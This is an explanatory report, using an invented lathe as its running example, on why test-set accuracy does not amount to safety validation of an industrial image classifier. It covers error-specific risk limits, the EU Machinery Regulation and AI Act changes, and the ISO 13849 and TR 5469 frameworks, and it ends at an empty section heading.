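# Why test-set results do not validate an industrial part classifier, and what can be claimed instead

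## What a part classifier does, and what "validation" means

A part classifier is a computer program that assigns an image of a workpiece to one entry in a fixed list of part types. Factories use such programs where several kinds of part share a conveyor or a machine and the next step depends on which kind has arrived. The result may determine which program a robot runs or which settings a machine tool uses. Most current part classifiers are neural networks, so the rule for distinguishing parts is fitted to labelled photographs during training rather than written by a programmer.

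To show that a classifier works, developers usually report its accuracy, the share of correct answers on images they kept out of training. Where a wrong answer can injure someone, the machine's builder has to show instead that the machine meets its safety requirements in its intended use, which engineers call validation. Machine-learning developers use the same word for an early step in building a model, so readers can easily mistake an accuracy figure labelled "validation" for evidence that the machine meets its safety requirements, even when nobody has collected that evidence.

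### The lathe

This report uses one invented example throughout. A camera at the loading station of a lathe photographs each workpiece, and a classifier assigns it to type A, B, C or D. The lathe's controller uses the type to set the spindle speed and the grip force of the chuck (the jaws that hold the part). Type D parts are heavy and must spin more slowly than the light type A parts. If the classifier mistakes a D for an A, the lathe spins the part too fast, and it may leave the chuck and break through the guard.

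That misreading is the dangerous error in this example, while the others cost money. An A read as a D is turned too slowly. A D read as a B or C becomes scrap, but the example assumes that the chuck and guard can still hold it. The cell makes 60 parts an hour, of which 3 are type D.

The developers measured the finished classifier on a test set of 4,000 labelled images, 1,000 of each type, and found 12 errors. A confusion matrix counts, for each true type, how often the model gave each answer:

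| True type | Read as A | Read as B | Read as C | Read as D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 998 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 997 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 996 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2 | 997 |

The diagonal shows the correct answers, 3,988 of 4,000, so the accuracy is 99.7%. In nine of the 12 errors, the classifier read another part as D, and in the other three it read a D part as B or C. The bottom left cell, which counts the dangerous error, is zero. This is a good result, and a developer who brings it to a safety engineer may reasonably wonder what more is needed.

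### How the classifier arrives at an answer

A digital image is a grid of numbers, and a neural network is a long calculation on them. As Doran (2022) describes in *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications*, each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer has one output for each class, so the lathe's network outputs four numbers.

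Training sets the weights. A program runs a labelled image through the network, compares the four outputs with the label, and works back through the layers to calculate how each weight should change to bring the outputs closer to the label, a step called back-propagation. The program goes through the whole collection many times, and each pass is called an epoch. Developers don't specify which features distinguish the parts, so the weights come to reflect whatever separated the photographs of D from the rest. This may include D's wider flange, but it may also include a lamp that was on when the photographs were taken.

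The four raw outputs have no fixed scale. A final formula called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. For outputs $z_A, z_B, z_C, z_D$, the score of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}+e^{z_C}+e^{z_D}}$$

Suppose the outputs are 1.0 for A, 2.0 for B, 0.5 for C and 6.0 for D. The exponential of D's output is 403.4 and the four exponentials total 415.2, so the classifier returns D with a confidence score of 0.97, and the other types share the remaining 0.03. Softmax only compares the four outputs with one another, so this score may not equal the probability that the answer is right. Developers have to measure whether 97% of answers with a score of 0.97 are right, a property called calibration.

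Chance also affects training, because common tools select the training images at random from the collection and shuffle them in every epoch. Doran trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on two similar platforms for 1,000 epochs each. The recognition rates were similar, but the false positives differed in number and location. So the lathe's confusion matrix describes only one set of weights. A second training run on the same photographs could reach 99.7% again with a different dozen errors, which could include reading a D as an A.

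### Training, validation and test images

Developers divide their labelled images into three sets before training. They use the training set to fit the model's weights, and the validation set to compare versions of the model, such as versions with different numbers of layers or trained for different numbers of epochs. They leave the test set unused until they have made those choices, then use it to measure the finished model's performance.

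The test images must be separate from the validation images because developers use the validation split to choose between versions of the model. Suppose they try twenty versions that are all equally good. Some will score higher than others on the validation split by luck. The developers will keep the one with the highest score, and that score will overstate how well it does on fresh images. Only images that were not used to make the choice give a fair figure. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) goes further and assigns the test set to a separate quality or certification team, so that the developers never see it. It also asks the applicant to check that no image from that set was used to develop the model.

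Images should be split between training and testing by object, because two photographs of the same object are hardly independent examples. *Workpiece Image-based Tool Wear Classification in Blanking Processes* (2021) gives an industrial example of a proper split. Its 7,440 images come from 1,860 workpieces, each photographed from four sides, and all the images of any one workpiece went either to training or to testing. If the images had been split at random, the model would have been tested on many workpieces that also appeared in its training data, photographed from another side.

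The middle split was already called "validation" in a 1996 pattern-recognition textbook, which used it alongside "training" and "test". *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (2024) cites that textbook and suggests "tuning set" as a name medical readers would easily understand. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) notes that cross-validation, the repeated re-splitting of the training data, is also called "internal validation". Doran has developers reserve about 30% of the samples for a "validation run" and retrain or rearrange the layers if the results disappoint. This is tuning, and it leaves no untouched images for a final measurement. *Model Calibration and Validation From A Statistical Inference Perspective* (2023) reviewed the statistical literature and found significant inconsistencies in what authors mean by model validation. From here on, "validation split" means the tuning images,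 and "validation" alone has its engineering sense.

### Verification and validation

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, keeps an online vocabulary called Electropedia. Its *verification* entry defines the word as confirmation, by objective evidence, that something meets specified requirements, and adds that for software this happens at various stages of development. The *validation* entry (2024) gives nearly the same definition, except that the requirements are those "for a specific intended use or application". A note to the entry refers to confidence that a system can achieve its intended use in its operational environment. Engineers often summarize verification as "Are we building the system right?" and validation as "Are we building the right system?", as *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence*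 (2025) does.

Suppose the specification for the lathe's classifier requires 99.5% accuracy on the agreed test set. Checking that the result of 99.7% meets this requirement is verification. Verification does not establish whether 99.5% accuracy was a sensible requirement. A classifier that read 12 of the 1,000 D parts as A, and made no other mistake, would also score 99.7% and pass.

| Activity | What it examines | The question at the lathe |
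|---|---|---|
| Tuning on the validation split | Rival versions of the model | Which version should the developers keep? |
| Measuring on the test set | The finished model | How often is it right on these 4,000 images? |
| Verification | The product of one development step | Does the classifier meet its specification? |
| Validation | The lathe with camera, controller, chuck and guard | Does the cell meet its safety requirements in daily production? |

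International standards separate these meanings of "validation". *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (SIST, 2026), the Slovenian edition of the general AI vocabulary ISO/IEC 22989, lists "Validation and test data" among machine learning concepts and gives "AI verification and validation" its own heading. Its AI system life cycle includes a verification and validation stage before deployment and "continuous validation" once the system is in operation. ISO 13849-2 is dedicated to validating the safety-related parts of machine controls.

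*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) points out that using a validation split is part of designing the algorithm, so this testing has few links to the operational constraints in the specification. Developers of the lathe classifier can therefore tune it for months without anyone asking how fast a type D part leaves the chuck.

### Accuracy as the evidence

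Papers on part classifiers and inspection systems rely heavily on accuracy as a measure. In 2023, Kim, Frommknecht, Bieberstein and two colleagues described an end-of-line inspection system for the manufacturer Witzenmann. A robot places each finished component under a camera, a neural network classifies its quality, and the system sorts it into a bin accordingly. The trained models reach up to 98.7% accuracy on the test data. The researchers clearly report this as test accuracy, and they built a demonstrator with the company, which is more than many papers offer. But accuracy alone does not show how many errors are good components rejected and how many are faulty components sent to customers, and a manufacturer would care about these errors very differently.

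*A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (Delphin, Soraruf and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Fraunhofer Italia that uses one overhead camera to follow a person assembling a pneumatic piston. Small classifiers check whether certain components are the right way round. The paper reports "validation" accuracies of 96.6% for the front cover and 95.8% for the rear cover, but the word is misleading here because it refers only to the validation split. Both figures are from the last training epoch, whereas the system ran the version of each classifier that the developers had selected as the best, so they may not describe the weights in use. The object detector's scores also come from validation images, 241 of them, although its dataset included 324 test images.

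A third classifier, for the piston rod, scored 28.5%. It had three orientations to choose from, so guessing would score about 33% on an even mix. The study used it anyway, and the logic that passed or failed each assembly stage could draw on its outputs. Delphin and colleagues disclose all of this, call the rod classifier preliminary, and write that the study is not an "in-production validation". They use "validation" there in the engineering sense, although their results table uses it in the other sense. Eight participants worked through 70 valid trials on a system that included a classifier no better than chance, so a system that runs smoothly is poor evidence that each of its classifiers works.

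The closest real example to the lathe is a spray-coating cell that Ferreira, Moreira and Neto (2013) built and described in *A low-cost laser scanning solution for flexible robotic cells*. The cell uses a laser scan to classify each workpiece as a smooth, horizontally wavy or vertically wavy plate, and the class selects the robot's program. Ferreira and colleagues wanted an almost perfect classifier because a wrong class could lead to collisions. They reported "near 100%" accuracy, supported by two measured features averaged over five tests for each kind of plate. The features separate the three kinds widely, but five tests per kind give very little information about how often a collision would happen in a year of production. Ferreira and colleagues also write that the classification algorithm needs further validation.

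Later work has better test sets but leaves much the same gap. *IC Classifier* (Lin and Nie, 2023) sorts 58,696 three-dimensional models of components into 67 categories and supports its method with a confusion matrix, curves of true against false positives and a comparison with an earlier network. It doesn't test the method on a machine, and research on a recognition method doesn't have to. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) reaches 99.26% on held-out images of surface defects from a public dataset, and ends by calling for validation in real industrial conditions.

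Gupta, Tao and Choi (2026), in *CALIPER*, tested their classifier on a robot arm. Their gears, nuts and screws look so alike that size is often the best way to tell them apart, but the usual image preparation crops each part and scales it to a standard format, which removes the size difference. If the lathe's type D were a larger type A, the same preparation would erase the difference the guard depends on. With depth measurements added, the system correctly identified 88.2% of parts among 16 known types, on test images that were not used in its development. It also identified 17 of 18 parts in the robot trial, which is closer to actual use than any other result here, but small.

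### The thesis, and a sensible objection

These cases suggest that validation concerns a machine in use, whereas a test score describes a model on collected data. If that is right, no test score, however high, amounts to validation by itself. The rest of the argument is a test of this thesis.

A test engineer will object, with good authority, that testing is how people validate things. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* counts testing among the main methods for both verification and validation. IUPAC, the chemists' union, uses the same definition of validation as the electrical engineers, and a note to its *validation* entry says that the objective evidence is the result of a test or of another form of determination, such as an alternative calculation. Both vocabularies allow simulated conditions of use, so the engineer may ask why 4,000 photographs of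 real workpieces should not count as a simulation of a working day at the lathe.

IUPAC also cites a definition from the international vocabulary of metrology, under which validation is verification "where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use". Under that definition, the lathe's test could be part of a validation if someone had first derived the requirement from the hazard and shown that the images represent what the camera will encounter. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* aims to meet the second condition by calling for a test set that covers the variations of the operating domain, includes rare cases and weights them by how often they will occur. The operating domain is the written list of parts, lighting, positions and other conditions for which the classifier is meant to work.

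A test counts towards validation only if it checks a requirement within an operating domain, and the accuracy figure contains neither. The lathe's developers have so far produced neither. Even if they had both, their test would cover the classifier but not the controller that acts on its output or the guard that has to hold if that output is wrong.

### Advice or decision

Doran concluded more bluntly in 2022 that false positive rates persistently stay between 0.5% and 5%, so nobody can assume a classifier is reliable, and that this confines such classifiers to "consultative and not determinative functions". He had quality inspection in mind, where a factory can choose to reject some good products so that fewer faulty ones get through. Safety certification requires proof that the function is correct, which he thought nobody could then guarantee for a neural network. He expected the authorities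 to help developers find a "caging strategy" that limits the harm from wrong answers.

This is one author's view at one date, in a paper he calls relatively informal. The later figures do not clearly overturn it. Kim and colleagues' best model was wrong on 1.3% of its test data and *RobustDefect-LLM* on 0.74%, but these are overall error rates, not false positive rates, so the comparison is loose. *RobustDefect-LLM* also follows Doran's advice in practice, since its rules let only 12.22% of cases through automatically and send the rest to a person for review.

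The lathe's 0.3% would fall just below his range, but his argument depends less on the exact rate than on what happens after a wrong answer. By that measure, the lathe's classifier is determinative, because its output sets the clamping force and spindle speed, and nobody checks it before the spindle starts.

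## Deciding whether the classifier carries a safety function

How reliable the lathe's classifier has to be depends on what its mistakes do, so the safety work starts with the machine. An engineer takes each wrong answer in turn, assumes the classifier has given it, and follows the consequences through the controller to the moving parts and to anyone within reach. At this stage, the engineer ignores how often the classifier gives that answer.

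### Following a wrong answer through the machine

Four part types allow twelve possible wrong answers, because each type can be mistaken for any of the other three. For each wrong answer, the engineer writes down the command the controller will send, what that command does to the part in the chuck, and who could be standing nearby. If the classifier reads a D as an A, the heavy part comes loose and endangers the operator, who may be in front of the guard with the next workpiece. The other eleven errors lead to scrap or lost time.

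This entry is different because the energy of a thrown part grows with its mass and with the square of its speed. Suppose a D weighs four times as much as an A, and A's program runs the spindle twice as fast as D's. If both parts leave the chuck at a speed proportional to the spindle speed, each carries the same energy under its own program, but a D under A's program carries four times as much. A guard that would stop either part in normal production might not stop a D run under A's program.

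The list should also include faults that don't appear in the confusion matrix. If the camera fails to photograph a part, the controller may keep the class of the previous part. If the previous part was an A and the new one is a D, the lathe does the same dangerous thing even though the classifier made no mistake. Testing the classifier on labelled images cannot reveal this fault, because it lies in how the controller handles a missing classification.

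### The same model in three jobs

The result of the trace depends on the classifier's job. Suppose a factory uses the same network design to sort parts into bins, to reject cracked brake components, and to set the lathe's spindle speed.

| Use | Wrong answer | What the machine does | Who could be hurt | What the error affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting into bins | D read as A | Pushes the part into the wrong bin | Nobody, if the bins only go to storage | Quality and cost |
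| Rejecting cracked brake components | Cracked read as sound | Puts the part in the box for delivery | People in or near the finished vehicle | Safety of another product |
| Setting spindle speed | D read as A | Spins a heavy part too fast | The lathe operator | Safety of the machine |

Bin sorting is usually harmless, but the engineer has to check where the parts go after the bin. If the A bin feeds a second lathe that always runs A's program, a sorting error causes the spindle error at that lathe. A sorting error may also lead a worker to expect a light box and strain their back lifting a heavy one. The claim that a classifier "only sorts" therefore depends on where the parts go, and a change to the factory layout can make it false.

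If the classifier misses a crack in one of the brake components, the inspection machine's operator is in no more danger than before, because the machine handles cracked and sound parts the same way. But a driver who depends on that brake months later may be in danger. The classifier therefore plays no part in the safety of the inspection machine, but the brake manufacturer relies on it for the safety of the brake and so needs a limit on missed cracks. Calling this job "quality control" is accurate for the machine, but it can hide the risk to the driver.

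A classifier that sets the spindle speed carries a safety function. So does the one in the spray-coating cell that Ferreira and colleagues built, where a wrong class could cause a collision.

A safety function is one whose failure can immediately raise the risk of injury. Choosing a spindle speed fits this description as long as nothing else prevents the wrong speed. This holds even if speed selection is ordinary production control and the factory bought the classifier to save time, as the lathe's builder may argue. The lathe currently has no separate device that weighs each part and blocks A's program for heavy ones. If it did, that device would carry the safety function, and the classifier could go back to being a production tool.

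### When the law requires an outside assessor

This decision has legal consequences in the European Union. Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, applies from 20 January 2027. According to a European Parliament summary, Part A of the Regulation's Annex I lists six categories of machinery that a third party must assess. Four are familiar hardware, such as vehicle servicing lifts. The other two concern machine learning, and IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reproduces their wording.

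Item 5 covers safety components that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Item 6 covers machinery with embedded systems of that kind, where those systems have not been placed on the market separately, and it applies "in respect only of those systems". If the lathe's builder develops the classifier and sells it inside the lathe, item 6 is relevant, and the compulsory assessment covers only the classifier system. If a supplier sells the camera and classifier as a separate safety component, the supplier has to consider item 5.

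The third party is a notified body, an independent organisation authorised in the EU to assess the conformity of certain products. Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that manufacturers of Part A products must involve one. Manufacturers of machines in Part B of the same annex can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards (standards the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law) that cover every relevant requirement. Part A manufacturers don't have this option, even if they fully apply such standards.

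According to the minutes, type-examination certificates issued under the old Directive remain valid until they expire, but the machines they cover must meet any new requirements that apply to them. A notified body can issue a supplementary certificate covering AI safety, protection against cyberattack, or both. A builder who adds a classifier to a certified lathe may therefore be able to keep the existing certificate and have only the new risks assessed.

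### Does a frozen network evolve?

The lathe's network doesn't learn during operation. Its developers fixed the weights before delivery, so it should classify an identical image the same way in its tenth year as in its first. Engineers and lawyers disagree about whether such a network has "self-evolving behaviour" because the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of the term.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the law covers any system whose behaviour was learned from data, even if the learning ended before delivery, because learned behaviour is harder to predict than a programmer's rules. Its list of affected systems includes pre-trained neural networks used for classification, which describes the lathe's classifier. Intertek bases this on "expert interpretations" without naming the experts, and it also sells AI assurance services, so its article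 is better evidence that the broad reading exists than that it is correct.

The Regulation's wording gives some support to the narrow reading. Its general principles, which IBF Solutions quotes, require the risk assessment to include hazards that, at the time of sale, are foreseeable as "an intended evolution" of the machine's self-evolving behaviour. A frozen network will not evolve. If every trained model were self-evolving, the term would also add nothing to the phrase "using machine learning approaches" that follows it.

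But under the narrow reading, a lathe that slightly adjusted its classifier in service would need a notified body, while a lathe with a frozen classifier never tried on the production line would not. Freezing the weights before delivery hardly makes the operator safer.

In September 2025, four European industry associations, including the machine-tool builders' association CECIMO, asked the Commission to delay the assessment duty for items 5 and 6 until at least 24 months after the Commission's guide to the Regulation had settled their meaning. Their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) argued that uncertainty about these items affects the choice of a machine's architecture, particularly where software is involved.

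ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, replied that Annex I is already clear enough. ETUC describes the duty as applying whenever a machine uses AI as part of a safety function, which is in practice the broad reading, though it doesn't discuss frozen networks. It also pointed out that nobody knew when the guide would be ready, so a delay tied to the guide could last indefinitely. It added that notified bodies don't have to wait for harmonised standards either, because accreditation can rest on a review of their procedures and staff and on demonstrations with test models.

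The associations dropped the AI part of their request in an updated paper published in March 2026. IBF Solutions found no stated reason for the change and suggested that the associations may have wanted to concentrate on cybersecurity. The meaning of the two items is therefore still unsettled, though they are due to apply in January 2027. The Commission's guide was unfinished in April 2026, and the Commission told the expert group that the guide will be purely supportive and non-binding. In the same meeting, during a discussion of seat belts, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text regardless of the guide.

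The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) include a sheet on items 5 and 6, which is a sensible place for the lathe's builder to start. In the meantime, it would be reasonable for the builder to plan on the broad reading, because paying for an assessment it didn't need is a lesser mistake than selling lathes without a compulsory certificate.

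### What Regulation 2026/1744 changed

A second law, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. An AI system built into a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs third-party assessment under one of the product laws listed in the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

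A component counts as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Under one amendment, a component fulfils a safety function only if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. An explanatory recital leaves it to the provider, the company responsible for the AI system, to determine that purpose.

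A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of activities such as automation, performance optimisation and quality control. Under Article 6(1b), however, an AI system still qualifies as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

The bin sorter falls under the exclusion as long as its bins lead nowhere dangerous. The lathe's classifier may not meet the test based on purpose if the builder describes its purpose as automation, but it still qualifies because of what happens when it fails, since a wrong class can send a part through the guard.

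The brake inspector is harder to categorize. Article 6(1b) doesn't specify whose health and safety must be in danger, so a missed crack that endangers a driver seems to fit its wording. But the inspector is high-risk by this route only if the product it belongs to needs third-party assessment, and an inspection machine that is safe for its operator often doesn't. The brake manufacturer should therefore not treat the lack of a high-risk label as evidence that missed cracks are acceptable.

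Because of the condition about third-party assessment, the meaning of "self-evolving", which is undefined, can determine both whether the builder needs a notified body and whether the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to the classifier. If a frozen network falls outside item 6, and nothing else requires third-party assessment of the lathe, its classifier isn't high-risk under the Act, however dangerous its errors are.

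The largest change for machine builders is that Regulation 2026/1744 moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A laws. For products under Section B laws, only a few articles of the Act apply, and the detailed requirements have to come through the product law.

To replace the direct requirements, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. It will do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious-incident reporting.

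Under the enacting text, the delegated acts "shall apply by 2 August 2028", so the Commission has to adopt them earlier. Parliament and the Council then have two months to object, and either can extend that period by another two months.

Machine builders could misread the word "validation" in the AI Act's data rules. Article 10, as amended, refers to "training, validation and testing data sets", using the word in its machine-learning sense. Having a validation split does not satisfy any requirement of the Machinery Regulation.

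### Duplicated rules or a gap

Industry associations had campaigned for the move. VDMA, the German machine builders' association, argued in a statement during the negotiations that the law already regulates machine safety strictly, including the use of AI, so a second set of rules would burden firms without closing any loophole. ZVEI, the electrical industry association, counted 48 trade associations in support in its *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026). It asked for a single assessment process at the same level of protection and cited practical cases in which double conformity procedures cause problems.

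The argument is persuasive for the lathe, because machinery law already requires its builder to assess the risk of a thrown part. Making the builder document the same hazard again in a different format for a different assessor makes little sense. But the AI Act already offered some relief. A recital to Regulation 2026/1744 refers to existing provisions that let manufacturers include AI risks in the risk and quality management they already carry out. The amount of duplication therefore depended partly on how well those provisions would work in practice.

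Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, describes the bargaining that followed. Parliament's negotiators wanted to remove all the regulated product sectors from the Act's direct rules, and the German chancellor personally lobbied for industry's position. Most member states were initially unsympathetic. The deal of 7 May 2026 removed only machinery, one of twelve sectors, from those rules. Caroli warned that the wider exemption would have left the sectors in legal uncertainty until their own laws were updated, and given the bodies writing the standards more work.

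In Social Europe in August 2026, representatives of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argued that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties on matters such as data governance, and that nobody knows how fully the Commission will carry those duties over. They imagined a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and keeps no record that would explain the failure. Manufacturers may use AI Act standards in the meantime, but standards can only explain how to meet legal duties, not create them.

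The dates weaken part of this complaint. Regulation 2026/1744 also postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028, the date by which the machinery rules must apply. If the Commission meets its deadline, the requirements for machinery will apply no later than those for medical devices. Machine builders also have to meet the Machinery Regulation from January 2027, including its compulsory assessment for items 5 and 6. The unions' stronger point is that other sectors can already read the requirements they will face in 2028, whereas a lathe builder designing a machine today has only a promise of "consistent" protection.

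The unions also fear a narrower definition of a safety component. A position paper by the industry association VDMA proposed one, which would have limited the term to components that a product doesn't need in order to function, or that normal components could replace. The lathe cannot choose a program without knowing the part type, so under that wording its builder could have argued that the classifier was necessary and therefore not a safety component. Legislators left these words out of the AI Act, but VDMA had taken them from the Machinery Regulation's definition, so the same argument may still arise under item 5. Item 6 doesn't use the term "safety component", which makes it the safer guide for a classifier built into the lathe.

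Progress since the summer has been modest. IBF Solutions' overview, last updated on 11 November 2026, still describes the delegated acts as envisaged, although the ETUC article had reported in August that the Commission had launched a proposal. On 14 October 2026 the EU's Official Journal cited the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management. Until machinery has its own AI standards, high-risk systems that follow harmonised standards under the AI Act are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Machinery Regulation. The delegated acts have yet to add most of those requirements, and a quality management standard wouldn't specify how many D parts the classifier may read as A.

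### Placing the lathe in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The builder can find technical guidance in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on functional safety and AI. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control systems working correctly. IBF Solutions describes the report as the first basis for developing and controlling AI-based safety functions. The report sorts applications by what the AI does, which it calls the usage level, and by how well engineers can assure the technology.

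| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | The classifier sets the spindle speed and nothing checks it |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | A model reports signs of wear in a safety sensor |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically in that work | A tool generates part of the safety program |
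| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A tool suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The classifier proposes a speed and a separate device blocks dangerous ones |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | The classifier sorts finished parts into storage bins |

The lathe classifier is currently at level A1. Adding a separate device to block dangerous speeds could move it to level C. The classifier would still affect safety, because the device would have to act whenever a D part was read as an A part, and this would happen more often if the classifier got worse. The brake inspector is at level D if we consider only the inspection machine and, again, not the driver.

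The technology classes run from I to III. Engineers can develop and review a class I technology fully under existing functional safety standards. Those standards aren't enough for class II, but engineers can identify further methods that give the technology the properties it needs. For class III, they can't identify a sufficient set of methods. A short decision rule learned from data, which an engineer can read line by line, may belong in class I. The lathe's neural network doesn't, because nobody can review its weights against a specification as they would ordinary code. To argue that it belongs in class II, its builder has to show which further methods give it the properties it needs, and a test score of 99.7% is at most one part of that argument.

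A technical report gives guidance but sets no requirements, so the builder cannot certify the lathe against TR 5469. ISO and IEC are drafting a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to set requirements for AI in functional safety. For now, the builder and the notified body have to agree between themselves on the methods for the lathe, starting from the one listed hazard that can injure someone.

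## Turning tolerable risk into a limit on each kind of error

To set a safety requirement, the engineer decides how often the lathe may throw a part through its guard, then calculates from that how often the classifier may read a D as an A. Developers often choose an accuracy target such as 99.5% because they expect their model to reach it. The engineer's limit does not depend on the model's score, and it may be far stricter than the developers expected.

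### From the hazard to a performance level

Machine builders usually start from ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer et al., 2025) explains how to apply it. The builder estimates the risk of each hazard from the severity of the harm and its probability. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether they could still avoid injury. If the risk is too high, the builder first tries to design out the hazard, then adds safety functions to reduce the remaining risk. The builder assigns each safety function a required performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest).

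A risk graph in the standard leads to this level through three choices:

| Factor | Lower choice | Higher choice | The lathe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Slight, usually reversible injury | Serious, usually irreversible injury or death | Higher: a heavy part can kill |
| Exposure | Rare or short | More than once every 15 minutes, or over a twentieth of operating time | Higher: the operator loads a part every minute |
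| Avoidance | Possible under certain conditions | Hardly possible | Higher: nobody can dodge the part |

The standard lists several factors that affect avoidance, and a single factor in the worst class is enough for the higher choice. A hazard moving faster than 1 metre per second is in that class. At 1,000 revolutions a minute, a point 10 cm from the spindle's axis moves at about 10 metres per second.

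When making these choices, the builder may assume that protection independent of the control system, such as a solid guard, works. That assumption doesn't help here, because a D at A's speed may break through the guard.

Taking the higher option in all three choices leads to performance level e. Hauke and colleagues reach the same level for a paper-cutting machine whose operator reaches under the blade in every cycle. A builder may go down one level if documented facts, such as reliability data or the accident history of comparable machines, show that the dangerous event is unlikely. But a low accident count on machines that already have level e protection doesn't justify a lower level, since the protection may be the reason for it. The lathe's builder has no such history for a new classifier.

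The rest of the example nevertheless assumes a target of $10^{-6}$ dangerous events an hour, the upper limit of level d. This is ten times more lenient than the risk graph suggests, so the example errs in the classifier's favour.

### From events per hour to errors per part

Each performance level corresponds to a range of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. The abbreviation comes from an older name, "probability of dangerous failure per hour". The 2023 edition of the standard changed the name but not the technical content, according to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an overview from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association. PFH applies to safety functions that a machine needs more than once a year, so it applies to the lathe, which needs the right speed for a type D part three times an hour.

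Dividing the hourly target by three gives the share of D parts that the classifier may read as A:

$$\frac{10^{-6}\ \text{events per hour}}{3\ \text{type D parts per hour}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{-7}\ \text{per type D part}$$

This is one dangerous error in three million D parts. The same division gives a limit for each performance level:

| Performance level | PFH range per hour | Dangerous errors must stay below |
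|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 1 in 30,000 D parts |
| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 1 in 300,000 |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 in 1 million |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 1 in 3 million |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1 in 30 million |

Even at a target of $10^{-6}$ an hour, a builder who sells 1,000 lathes that each run 4,000 hours a year would expect four dangerous events a year. The imagined classifier that also scores 99.7% but reads 12 of 1,000 D parts as A would cause one about every 28 hours.

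The factory can base its limits for the other errors on cost. If the test results held in production, the cell would scrap a misread D part about every 110 hours and turn another part too slowly about every six hours. A production manager may accept both rates. Halving these errors would improve the accuracy figure but would not make the operator safer.

### What the calculation assumes

The limit of $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ depends on several assumptions, and the builder should write them down beside it.

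One assumption is that every D read as an A causes the dangerous event. *The missing link* (2021) splits the rate of self-driving car crashes caused by misperception into three factors: how often the car is in a situation where the misperception matters, how often it misperceives in that situation, and how often a crash follows. At the lathe, the first factor is 3 D parts an hour, the second is the error rate to be limited, and the calculation sets the third to 1.

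The third factor is often below 1. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) cites earlier work showing that not every perception error leads to a collision, and offers a model for deriving the whole vehicle's failure rate from perception errors. An error's consequences can also vary with the machine's state. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a missed hazard can lead to a serious accident if the car is in a fast-braking state and a minor one in a slow-braking state.

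If tests of the chuck and guard showed that only one in ten of these errors released a part dangerously, the limit would rise to $3.3 \times 10^{-6}$. Without such tests, the only defensible assumption is that every one of these errors does.

The calculation also assigns the whole target to the classifier. Hauke and colleagues add up the PFH of all the subsystems that carry out a safety function in sequence, so the camera, controller and spindle drive also need shares of it. If those three used half, the classifier's limit would fall to about $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$.

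The limit also depends on the production mix. If a new order raised the number of D parts from 3 to 30 an hour, the limit would become ten times stricter, even though the classifier had not changed. The builder should therefore calculate the limit from the highest share of D parts that the lathe's instructions permit.

Finally, the example assumes that the chuck and guard can hold a D part at the speed used for B or C. If they can't, reading a D as a B or C is also dangerous. The classifier misread 3 of 1,000 D parts this way in the test, which would mean 0.009 events an hour, or 9,000 times the target.

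### Random failures and repeated mistakes

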